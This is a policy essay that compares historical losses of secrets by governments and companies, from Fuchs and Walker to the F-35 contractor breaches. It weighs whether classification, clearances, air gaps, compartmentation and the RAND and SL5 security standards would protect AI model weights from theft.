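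### The F-35 and Su Bin

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds with parts from many other companies. In 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of the plane's design and electronics data from contractors' networks, starting in 2007 or earlier. Former officials suspected China. The intruders encrypted the data as they copied it, so investigators could not tell exactly what was taken. The intruders apparently did not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection.

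Ladish explains that the hackers attacked less secure companies first and used that access to get into others. Attacks on less secure companies kept succeeding. In 2016 an intruder spent months in the network of an Australian subcontractor with about 50 employees and took some 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military aircraft. An Australian official later said the company had left default passwords in place, such as "admin" for the user "admin". Australia's cyber agency learned of the breach from a partner organization.

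Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who owned an aviation company and lived in Canada, told two hackers in China which people and companies to target, translated what they stole and looked for buyers. The hackers reported that after a year of preparation they had entered Boeing's network in January 2010 and taken 630,000 files on the C-17 military transport plane, at a cost of roughly $400,000. These are their own figures, and they had reason to impress their superiors. They also took data on the American F-35 and F-22 fighters. Canadian police arrested Su in 2014. He pleaded guilty in an American court in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

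China later built a transport plane and a stealth fighter that look much like the American ones. It is hard to judge how much the stolen files helped, because designers can copy an aircraft's shape from photographs.

The government is partly responsible for the contractors' failures. Much of the stolen data was sensitive but unclassified, so it stayed on ordinary company networks, just as OPM's clearance files stayed on ordinary government ones. The Pentagon had rules for protecting such data, but for years it mostly let companies vouch for their own compliance. It began phasing a certification requirement into its contracts only in November 2025, 16 years after the F-35 breach was reported, and even then it let many companies start by assessing themselves.

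### Trading firms and the cost of slowing down

Quantitative trading firms, which Aschenbrenner cites as examples of private secrecy, are the best evidence that a company can protect a valuable idea. Renaissance Technologies has run its Medallion fund for more than 30 years without outsiders learning how it makes its money. But these firms have advantages that AI developers lack. They have small staffs, they can pay departing employees not to work until their knowledge is out of date, and they have no customers who need to use the secret. They are also not an obvious priority for foreign intelligence services.

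We also hear little about their failures, since a firm may notice only falling profits when a rival copies its strategy. In 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, accusing them of copying a strategy that it said had earned about $1 billion the year before. The court case revealed publicly that the strategy involved options in India.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives another example, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. Each depends on secret keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. They routinely keep those keys safe, though the Dutch company DigiNotar went bankrupt in 2011 after an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates, and Microsoft lost a comparable key. These companies are still a better comparison than trading firms, because the whole internet relies on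 their keys every day without anyone needing to see them. Brundage thinks weights could work the same way, since even most AI researchers can use a model without direct access to its file.

An AI lab that slows down alone to improve security falls behind, and this incentive problem underlies the case for state control. When Brundage wrote, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor. He adds that strict security measures could annoy researchers enough to send them to a rival. Ladish guesses that stopping the most capable states would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and cites RAND's estimate that the necessary research could take five years. Both figures are rough, but they are far more than a company could spend without its competitors noticing the opportunity.

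A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical explanation. He said the company's leaders understand the danger, but nobody will fire them for bad security, while they would lose their power and their "chance at glory" if they fell behind. He admitted that he was guessing. Leaders with better motives would still face the same incentives. A trading firm that loses its secret loses its income, but an AI developer may not lose a single customer when a foreign spy service copies its weights, because the spies have every reason to keep quiet and most of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers.

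## What the state and private failures have in common and where they differ

Governments and companies have lost secrets in much the same ways. In the first ten cases in this table, governments held the secrets. In the other five, companies lost secrets or hackers went through companies to reach government agencies.

| Loss | What the taker got | Route | First theft to discovery | Who found it | Gain to the taker | Did the repair hold? |
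|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (Fuchs) | Plutonium bomb design | Insider | About 8 years | Army codebreakers | One to three years, disputed | Unclear; the spies left when the war ended |
| US Navy codes (Walker) | Cipher keys | Insider | Over 17 years | His ex-wife | Perhaps a million messages | Probably, for paper keys |
| W-88 warhead | Design information | Unknown | At least 3 years | The CIA, from a Chinese document | Help with small warheads, disputed | Lapses continued; no proven theft |
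| Army network (Manning) | 700,000 files | Insider | About 4 months | An online acquaintance | Publication | No; Snowden also used removable media |
| NSA (Snowden) | Up to 1.5 million documents | Insider | Nearly 11 months | His employer and the press | Publication; foreign gain unproven | Partly |
| Air National Guard (Teixeira) | Intelligence reports | Insider | About 14 months | Social media users | Standing in a chat group | No; Rahman used the same method |
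| NSA tools (Shadow Brokers) | Working exploits | Unknown | Up to 3 years | The Shadow Brokers' own posts | Little money; others used the tools | Unknown |
| CIA tools (Schulte) | Manuals and some code | Insider | Nearly 11 months | WikiLeaks | Publication | Unknown |
| OPM | Clearance and personnel files | Hackers | About 9 months | The agency's staff | People to approach; no proven recruitment | Partly |
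| Soviet radar institute (Tolkachev) | Fighter and missile data | Insider | About 6 years | Probably a former CIA trainee | Up to five years of research | Partly; a pass rule cut his deliveries |
| SolarWinds | Access to nine agencies | Hackers | About 8 months | FireEye, another victim | Agency email | Other suppliers failed later |
| Microsoft email | 60,000 State Department emails | Hackers | About a month | The State Department | Insight into US diplomacy | Unclear; Russian hackers got in another way |
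| Trenchant (Williams) | Eight exploits | Insider | 2½ years | The FBI | Tools to use and resell | Unknown |
| Google (Ding) | AI chip and data center designs | Insider | 19 months | Google | None known | Unknown |
| F-35 contractors | Terabytes of design data | Hackers | Not public | Not public | Hard to judge | No; a subcontractor lost more in 2016 |

### Patterns in the losses

Trusted insiders carried out nine of the fifteen thefts, seven from governments and two from companies. All seven government insiders chose to do it without a foreign service persuading them. Fuchs, Walker and Tolkachev volunteered to spy for the other side, and the four leakers acted on their own.

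The owner's staff discovered only three of the losses, at OPM, the State Department and Google, and none of those involved classified information. Owners of classified secrets usually learned of a loss from someone else, or from the thief. Those three organizations had kept records of who was reading data or sending it out, and their staff eventually checked them. The CIA's hacking center had not kept such records.

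Leakers were discovered within 14 months, because the owner of a secret learns of its loss when it is published. People who privately sold or gave secrets to one recipient went undetected for periods ranging from two and a half years to more than 17.

In most of the insider cases, someone noticed a problem beforehand. A naval analyst wondered about the codes, Manning's sergeant wrote memos, and Schulte's managers caught him restoring his own access. The warnings that mattered are easy to pick out in hindsight, but at the time they were mixed with many that led nowhere, such as the alarm over two Los Alamos disks that never existed. Teixeira's unit, however, withheld most of its warnings from the people responsible for assessing them.

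After a loss, governments mostly fixed the method that the last thief had used. The Pentagon disabled disc writing after Manning, but Teixeira later used paper. The response to a small case in 1985 was also narrow. Randy Jeffries was a messenger without a clearance at the Acme Reporting Company, which transcribed secret testimony for Congress and federal agencies. His job included tearing up secret papers and putting them in a dumpster in an alley. He took a stack home and offered it to the Soviets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) reports that the company had been lying to government inspectors about its procedures, and that the inspectors then changed how they ran their audits. The Navy's switch to electronic keys after Walker was a rare exception to this pattern.

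### Counting spies

The best count of American spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Pentagon set up in 1986 because of the Walker case. Its researchers keep a database of Americans who spied or tried to, compiled mainly from published accounts such as press reports and biographies. Herbig analyzes the 209 people in it who were active between 1947 and 2015. The database also includes people who weren't convicted of espionage because they defected, died or bargained down to a lesser charge, if there is clear evidence against them.

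At least 138 of the 209 people held a security clearance when they began. Another 62 did not, and more than half of those relied on an accomplice's access or on secrets they had kept or remembered from an earlier job. Volunteers outnumbered recruits 120 to 87. The authorities stopped 54 people before they passed anything on, successes that lists of famous spies leave out, but 56 people spied for five years or more.

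Contractors made up 11 or 12 percent of the spies who started before 1990 and 21 percent of those who started later. Herbig thinks the increase probably reflects the government's hiring of contractors after September 11, 2001, so it doesn't show that contractors are less loyal than civil servants.

The share of people who spied for five years or more fell from 37 percent of those who started before 1980 to 18 percent of those who started after 1990. Herbig calls this heartening, but the drop may partly result from the database's 2015 cutoff, which excludes, for example, a spy who began in 2005 and was caught in 2020. Long-running spies can take decades to expose. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, who later worked at the State Department, in 1983, and the public didn't learn of her spying until 2013. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn worked for Cuba for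 about 30 years before the FBI arrested them in 2009. More long-running cases that began after 1990 may still turn up.

The database also covers only American citizens, so it would leave out a spy like Fuchs, and it excludes foreign hackers. Its scope has widened over time. Classic espionage, or passing national defense secrets to a foreign government, accounts for about 95 percent of the people who began before 1990 but only 78 percent of the later ones. The rest include leakers and people who broke export laws. Herbig says there are undoubtedly more undiscovered spies, and that 209 people are too few for anything beyond simple percentages.

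Counts of Chinese espionage cover more kinds of theft. CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists 224 publicly reported cases directed at the United States since 2000. The list leaves out smuggling, spying on American firms in China, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over stolen intellectual property. Of the cases where CSIS could identify who was responsible and what they wanted, 46 percent involved hacking. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) describes an earlier collection of 274 cases, but that collection covers the whole world, so the two totals can't show a trend.

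CSIS warns that its list is probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". It found that 69 percent of the cases came to light after Xi Jinping took power, but says the growth in cases since 2009 may partly reflect more reporting and a government more willing to blame China. The list also has mistakes, such as a theft of Space Shuttle data from NASA that appears under April 2005 and again, in the same words, under April 2006.

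A count of incidents also gives a stolen paint formula the same weight as a stolen warhead design. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders the most damaging route in Chinese economic espionage, which is compatible with CSIS's finding that hacking is China's preferred method. Insiders at companies can operate for as long as those in government. CSIS's list includes Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer charged in 2008. Prosecutors said he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979.

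### Where governments and companies differ

Governments have often let far more people see a secret than an AI lab would need to. Hundreds of thousands of people could use the network that Manning copied from, while Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens at an AI lab need the details of a breakthrough. If each person with access independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying a secret, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 0.5 percent for 50 people, 22 percent for 2,500 and almost 100 percent for 100,000.

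The 1 in 10,000 figure is made up, and real people don't decide independently. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and relatives or friends brought in 11 of the 27 recruits in Herbig's latest group. But the number of people with access clearly matters, and it is largely a choice. Companies can be careless about it too, and governments can restrict a secret to a handful of people when they want to.

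Only a government can make people reveal their debts and foreign relatives on pain of prosecution, and send them to prison for keeping a classified document at home. It is hard to tell how much this vetting helps, because the 138 cleared spies are the ones it missed, and nobody knows how many it turned away or scared off. The threat of prison also protects companies, since prosecutors have convicted people who stole from Google and Trenchant. Sentences have ranged from 40 years for Schulte to less than one for Ding.

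Espionage law is also hard to use. The main statutes date from 1917 and don't mention classification. They require strict proof of what the accused knew and intended, which may be why prosecutors increasingly charge people as unregistered agents of a foreign government instead. Prosecutors also accept plea bargains to keep secrets out of open court, and the same concern kept Theodore Hall out of prison.

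Governments can usually tolerate slower work than a company racing its competitors can, as the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos showed. But officials don't always use that advantage. Tolkachev's institute at first dropped the pass rule that was stopping him, because its staff found the rule inconvenient.

Most of the detail about government failures comes from inspectors general, congressional committees, the GAO and public trials. Companies face less scrutiny of this kind. OpenAI, for example, was able to keep quiet about a 2023 intrusion. Agencies hide their failures too, as the CIA did until its report on the Vault 7 leak came up at a trial. But outsiders can usually study an agency's mistakes more closely than a company's, which makes the government's record look worse by comparison.

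### Secrets that held

The state has also kept some large secrets for a long time. Corona, the first American spy satellite program, returned photographs from 1960 to 1972, and the government did not declassify it until 1995. The CIA's foreword to *CORONA* (Ruffner 1995) ranks satellite and aerial reconnaissance among the country's "most closely guarded secrets".

The Air Force hid its Corona spy satellites behind a real scientific program called Discoverer, which put mice into space. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995) describes how Lockheed, which built the satellites, gave about 30 people the core work on the payload and told others only about their own part. This secrecy made the work harder. Engineers had to control the temperature inside the spacecraft without knowing what it contained. An order to keep the first photographs secret had become an order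 to destroy the capsule that carried them by the time it reached the workers, so they beat it to pieces. The project still moved fast. James Plummer, who ran it at Lockheed, gave some of the credit to secrecy, which kept away congressional committees and outside reviewers. The project also had an unlimited budget.

By the 1970s it was no secret that the United States had spy satellites, and the remaining secrets were mainly what they could see and how they worked. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, published a 1972 memo in which the defense secretary told the White House that the satellites' existence was "widely known". President Kennedy had made their existence secret partly because he feared that admitting to the flights would provoke the Soviets into interfering with them. President Carter acknowledged the satellites in 1978, and the State Department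 found that the feared consequences did not follow. That same year a jury convicted William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, of selling the Soviets the manual for a newer satellite.

The F-117, the first stealth fighter, was harder to hide because it had to fly. The Air Force decided to build it in December 1978 and first flew it in June 1981, but the Pentagon didn't admit it existed until November 1988, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). About 2,500 people worked at its base near Tonopah, Nevada. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) reports that most of them flew in every Monday and home every Friday, and their families knew not to ask where they had been. The pilots flew only at night. They also trained in the A-7, an older plane that gave the unit a cover story.

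The secrecy around the F-117 program eroded gradually. An F-117 crashed in California in 1986, and newspapers soon described the base and guessed at the number of aircraft. The next year an A-7 crashed, and reporters noticed that its pilot belonged to the same unit as the man killed in California. By 1988 the Pentagon could no longer justify the cost of hiding the whole program. It still protected the details, and withheld the aircraft's refueling data even from the crews who refueled the planes on their way to the Gulf War in 1990. The F-117s flew 1,300 missions in that war without a loss, which suggests that Iraq had not learned how to find them, though it may have lacked the means to do so anyway.

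The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades, until December 1997. In older codes, two people need to share a secret key before they can write to each other. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a key that its owner publishes, and only the owner's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ proposed such a system by 1970. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) credits Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks with a practical method in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson with another in 1974. (The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 method, but Schneier's version is the usual one.)

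Academics had worked out the same ideas by 1977. Two of them, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, did not know of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ's security was nearly perfect, but its lead lasted only a few years because secrecy doesn't stop others from having the same idea. Schneier adds that the British never recognized the importance of their discovery. Armies pass keys down the chain of command, so GCHQ had little reason to think about strangers who needed to exchange messages. The academics considered that problem, and modern online banking and commerce depend on their solution.

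Companies share the credit for two of these successes, since Lockheed built both Corona and the F-117 under the government's secrecy rules. Both accounts also come from Americans, who may not know what Moscow knew. A secret can be safe from reporters and most enemies while one foreign service has it. The Manhattan Project would have seemed a well-kept secret in August 1945, when the public had just learned of it, but Stalin's scientists already had the bomb design. The Navy's codes would also have seemed safe in 1984, when the Soviets had them.

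### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

We can't properly compare how well governments and companies keep secrets, because we don't know what share of their secrets each has lost. Nobody publishes a list of the secrets that remain safe, and the only known losses are those that someone discovered and disclosed.

Comparing the number of reported losses is fair only if outsiders learn of the same share of losses on both sides. Suppose that a government and a group of companies each hold 100 secrets. The government loses 10 and the public hears about 8, while the companies lose 20 and the public hears about 4. Newspapers would then report twice as many government failures, although the companies had lost twice as many secrets. These numbers are invented, but the public does hear about a larger share of government losses, and we don't know how much larger. For intelligence agencies the share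 may even be smaller than for companies, because the agencies have more power to hide a loss.

Dividing the known spies by the number of people with clearances wouldn't help either. The result would leave out undiscovered spies and ignore how much damage each spy did. Walker alone did more damage than thousands of loyal radiomen could prevent. The rate would also look negligible, since Herbig counted 138 cleared spies over 67 years, while the stolen OPM files alone covered nearly 20 million people who had applied for background checks, some of them for jobs that required no clearance.

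Governments and companies also faced different thieves. The KGB spent decades on the US Navy, and we don't know what would have happened if it had put the same effort into a private company with the same secrets. The difference in effort may be smaller with China, since 54 percent of the incidents that CSIS could classify sought commercial technology, 29 percent military technology and 17 percent information on civilian agencies or politicians. However, CSIS counted only attempts that became public and did not measure the effort behind each one.

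### Comparisons that still work

Manning and Snowden had clearances and copied files from networks that were separate from the internet. Such thefts may be rare, but even one shows that clearances and network separation together can't guarantee that a file won't be stolen.

Thefts that nobody has discovered would lengthen the average time to discovery if we could count them. The delays of months and years in the known cases therefore probably understate how long thefts generally go unnoticed, for governments and companies alike.

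The most useful comparisons are between two defenses that the same thief faced, because they don't depend on how many other thieves there were. Tolkachev delivered much less after his institute tightened its pass rule, although the CIA's caution explains part of the drop. The F-35 intruders got into contractors' ordinary networks but apparently not into the computers with no internet connection. Schulte's leak probably didn't include the better-protected folder of finished tools.

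The group that stole Microsoft's key has links to the 2009 campaign against Google, which afterward built protections that Microsoft lacked. The difference between these two private companies may be as large as any difference between private companies and the state.

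## Would classification, clearances and counterintelligence protect model weights?

Past losses show which defenses worked against particular thieves. To judge whether state control would protect model weights, we also need to know which defenses it would add and what kinds of theft each would stop.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the usual scale for weight security, with five levels defined by the attackers that each should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies.

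| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
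| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable spy services | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An employee who steals on his own initiative is a level 3 threat, but one whom a major spy service directs and equips is part of a level 4 or 5 operation. Reviewers reportedly put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3 in 2026, so neither could count on stopping even a routine operation by such a service.

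The security levels are based on expert judgment, and RAND's experts sometimes disagreed strongly. No AI developer is publicly known to have built a level 5 system, so we don't know how well one would work.

### The 2026 standard for level 5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes engineers from the AI labs, published a first draft of rules for level 5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so.

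Under their design, all work on the protected models takes place on an air-gapped network, which may link several buildings. Zones within that network, called Weight Enclaves, contain the weights and the chips that train and run the model. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that staff have already tested and signed, so researchers can't write and run new code there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives.

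Much of the rest of the standard comes from government practice. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and they plan to build later versions on the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold Secret data. The rooms it describes follow the construction rules for SCIFs, with soundproofing, shielding against radio signals and interlocking doors at every entrance. Staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and receive one of five sensitivity ratings. Only people with the top rating may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorized people must always be present.

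In some places the standard is stricter than the rules it is modeled on. For example, SCIF rules require specially protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, while Thiergart and colleagues require them for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area. Their ban on unapproved code in the enclaves would have hindered Chelsea Manning, who relied on a download program.

Elsewhere, a company has to use substitutes for things only the state has. Its own security chief approves its secure rooms, whereas a government official would approve a SCIF. The NSA's highest grade of encryption device is available only to the government and its contractors, so the standard uses two lower-grade devices from different suppliers in series. Thiergart and colleagues also say that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need the government's help with it.

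Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the standard calls for chips that can block access from the rest of the computer and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attack. A government that took over a lab would have to wait for the same chips and build the same buildings.

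### How a weights file differs from a bomb design

Klaus Fuchs could explain the implosion bomb from memory, but nobody can memorize a file of several terabytes. Weights are also easier to keep in a few places, because most people who work with a model never need to read the file, whereas Los Alamos had to share parts of the bomb design with the people building it. However, RAND says an engineer can leave with a model's architecture, the structure it has before training, in their head.

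A weapons laboratory can lock its drawings in a vault between uses, but every group of servers that runs a model needs a copy of the weights. A popular model runs day and night in many data centers.

The file's size gives its owner an advantage that governments rarely had with documents, because the owner can make it slow to steal. The time needed to send a file, in seconds, is

time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second.

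A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. The table compares it with a 3-kilobyte page of text describing a new training method.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the weights | Time to send the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | Almost instant |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 2.4 seconds |

At a limit of 1 megabit per second, stealing the weights would take 185 days. The owner may not notice in that time, since OPM's second intruder went undetected for about eleven months. A thief could also cut the time to 46 days by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, though the copy would probably perform somewhat worse.

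A tighter limit would help, but the model's answers have to leave through the same channel. Language models produce text in tokens, short pieces of words that average about four bytes in English. At 1 megabit per second, an enclave could send out about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Serving a million people at that rate would take about 1.6 gigabits per second, which would let a thief copy out the whole file in under three hours. A company could spread those customers over 1,600 separate groups of servers, each with its own limit. To steal the file as quickly, the thief would then have to break into many groups and take a different piece from each.

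Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. They suggest sending out only final answers and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside.

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a portable drive. Peter Williams of Trenchant used one to take exploits off an air-gapped network, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Enclaves that use drives for large transfers therefore need a second person to watch every copy being made.

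### Classification and criminal law

The executive order that governs most classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't simply classify a company's weights. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, treats nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. Before officials could classify weights, Congress would have to pass a similar law, or the government would have to gain control of the work by contract or ownership.

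Classification would mainly discourage careless sharing. The people who leaked Meta's LLaMA weights and an early Mistral model might have been more careful if they had faced prison. It would do less to deter professional spies, who have already accepted that risk, or hackers in Beijing, whom American police can't arrest.

Classification would also make thieves easier to convict. Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed for lack of proof that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, whereas Harold Martin and Nghia Pho went to prison merely for keeping secret material at home.

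The drawbacks would depend on what the government classified. If it classified the model's answers, only people with clearances could use the model. If it classified only the weights, the company could still sell access, but the servers holding them would have to respond to requests from the public internet, and rivals could still train their own models on the answers. Either way, researchers would need permission to publish work that revealed anything about the weights, and they could no longer take their experience freely to another employer.

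### Clearances

Government investigators can check police and intelligence records that a company can't see, which would help keep out someone like George Koval, who hid the years he had spent in Moscow. But a clearance doesn't stop hackers, and it is weak protection against an employee who becomes disloyal after getting one.

Thiergart and colleagues propose repeating their checks every 13 months for people with the top rating. Holders of the government's nuclear clearance are generally reinvestigated every five years, according to Republic World's *Jensen Huang’s ‘US Nuke Secrets’ Access Exposed?* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN. Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, received that clearance in 2019. The New York Times later reported that a Chinese businesswoman he had had a relationship with had ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang told Congress that his lawyers had advised him that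 he didn't need to disclose her on his forms. Whether or not the rules required him to, investigators who rely on such forms can miss what applicants don't think they have to report.

Clearances would make hiring much harder, because the United States normally gives them only to its own citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners at the Secret level and below. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The share at American labs may be lower, since a growing number of them stay in China to work. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, advised the government both to attract the best AI researchers from around the world and to raise security at AI labs.

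A recent arrest has increased the pressure to screen foreign staff. In October 2026 the FBI charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and permanent US resident, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that prosecutors also found photographs that appeared to show him scouting other rooms. He has not been convicted, and officials have not said he was working for a government. Amy Kremer of the campaign group Humans First warned of the danger from foreign nationals at AI companies and argued that "you don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information."

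If the charges are true, a citizens-only rule would have kept out Alfozan and many loyal colleagues, but not John Walker, Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen or Joshua Schulte, who were all American.

A lab could avoid most of the drawbacks of clearances by requiring them only for people who handle the weights directly. Everyone else could send the model questions and run approved experiments without being able to copy the weights. But the foreign-born researchers who develop new methods would still know them, so this approach would protect only the weights.

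### Compartmentation

Compartmentation suits weights because few people need the file to do their jobs. The SL5 standard requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the file, and at least one must be a custodian with the top rating. Someone like Edward Snowden would then need an accomplice or a way around the controls, but two custodians working together could still steal the weights.

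Methods are much harder to divide up. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways a rival could get them. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. The researchers nevertheless treat compartmentation as the central principle for protecting methods, because it means fewer people know a whole method.

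The loss from stolen methods could be very large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who stole a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power they would otherwise need.

They think level 4 or 5 protection for methods would change how a lab works, since it could mean isolating teams in shielded buildings and restricting researchers' travel and communications. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so strict compartments would probably slow them down. A lab might therefore aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods. That would save time, but a rival that got the methods and had enough chips could train its own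 model.

### Secure rooms and air gaps

Judging by the supplier intrusions, an air gap is a government's best defense against remote hackers. An air gap around model weights would stop an intruder with a stolen password or signing key, unless he could also get someone or something across it.

Secure rooms protect against spying by people nearby. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices, microphones and video equipment from the protected areas and require inspections of important hardware for tampering. These rules would have made it harder to hide a recorder in a conference room, but only if the company had held its sensitive meetings inside the secure area.

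The costs are highest here, because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems and so can't serve ordinary customers. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more as an in-house researcher than as a product. Labs may reach that point, but until then they need customers to pay for their chips. A lab could keep its newest model in-house and sell an older one, but the older one would still be worth stealing for some months.

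Research inside the enclaves would be slower too, because staff would have to test and sign code before running it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training one model across several distant sites might become impossible. Training data from outside can also contain planted material meant to corrupt the model, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find it.

### Counterintelligence

Foreign spy services can get the same secret in several ways. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, and that China also buys data from commercial vendors and intercepts data in transit. A lab that blocks one route may only push spies toward another, so the government's ability to watch the spies is useful whichever route they choose.

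Counterintelligence could warn a lab that a foreign service was interested in a particular employee, or find stolen material in a buyer's hands, as the FBI did with Trenchant's exploits. It would do little against a leaker who had never talked to a foreign service. It might also miss a well-hidden spy for years, and a traitor inside the counterintelligence agency could warn the foreign service.

Unlike air gaps, counterintelligence wouldn't slow research or get in the way of customers. It would mainly hurt foreign-born staff, who would attract more suspicion. AI labs could then find it harder to recruit, as the weapons laboratories did after the Wen Ho Lee case.

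To get the full benefit, labs have to report incidents to the FBI, which OpenAI failed to do in 2023. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" that AI companies and the government must guard against, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. At its first meeting the group set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

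### One project or several

State control could mean merging the labs into a single project. The research organization Forethought discussed this in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, which Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and their colleagues describe as a rough note. They begin with the case for merging, which is that one project would have fewer security systems that can fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any single lab and better access to the government's defenses.

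Hadshar and Davidson then give reasons why merging might not help. A single project would be a more tempting target, so China would probably attack it harder and sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It might also be bigger than all the separate labs combined. Merging reduces the number of security systems, but the number of people and buildings grows with the project's total size, and each new person is another possible insider threat. The government could also secure several labs without merging them, either by protecting them itself or by requiring the companies to pay for protection.

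An example with invented numbers shows how these points trade off. Suppose three labs hold models of similar quality, and each has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses them is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. A single project would then be safer even if heavier attacks doubled its risk to 40 percent. But thefts at different labs are not really independent, because one flaw in a shared supplier's software could expose all three at once, so merging would help less. If government help cut each separate lab's risk to 10 percent, the chance of losing at least one model would be 27 percent, and three labs would be safer than one project at 40 percent.

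Hadshar and Davidson don't claim to know the real numbers. They think merging projects is more likely to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the means and the strongest motive to respond with a bigger effort. That seems right, though they admit they are not security experts and that it might be possible to secure one project but not several. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate power.

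A merger would also give thieves a good opportunity during the transition, when staff would be moving models, accounts and equipment between companies while the new secure buildings were still being built.

### Government help without ownership

Companies can already get many of the government's security tools by becoming contractors. The SL5 standard mentions classified contracts, shared intelligence and new laws as ways to obtain better vetting. It also notes that, with the government's cooperation, a company might get NSA-certified encryption devices and chips from approved manufacturers through the Trusted Foundry program. In return, the company would have to accept government inspectors and show that foreign shareholders could not influence its classified work.

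*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* similarly concludes that a lab can reach the lower levels by itself but might need help from the national security agencies to reach levels 4 and 5. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that companies need the government, but not the further step to a government project.

Help alone doesn't solve the incentive problem, so the government would also have to make some of the measures compulsory for every leading lab. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort models by hazard, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff work in defense contractors' factories. The proposal mainly addresses dangerous models in general, but the same examiners could check who had access to the weights.

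Contractors under government supervision have a mixed record. Lockheed kept Corona and the F-117 largely secret, but the contractors who ran the weapons laboratories repeatedly broke the rules and paid small fines. Examiners would need the power to stop an AI lab from training or releasing a model, because a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars would do little to deter a company with billions in revenue.

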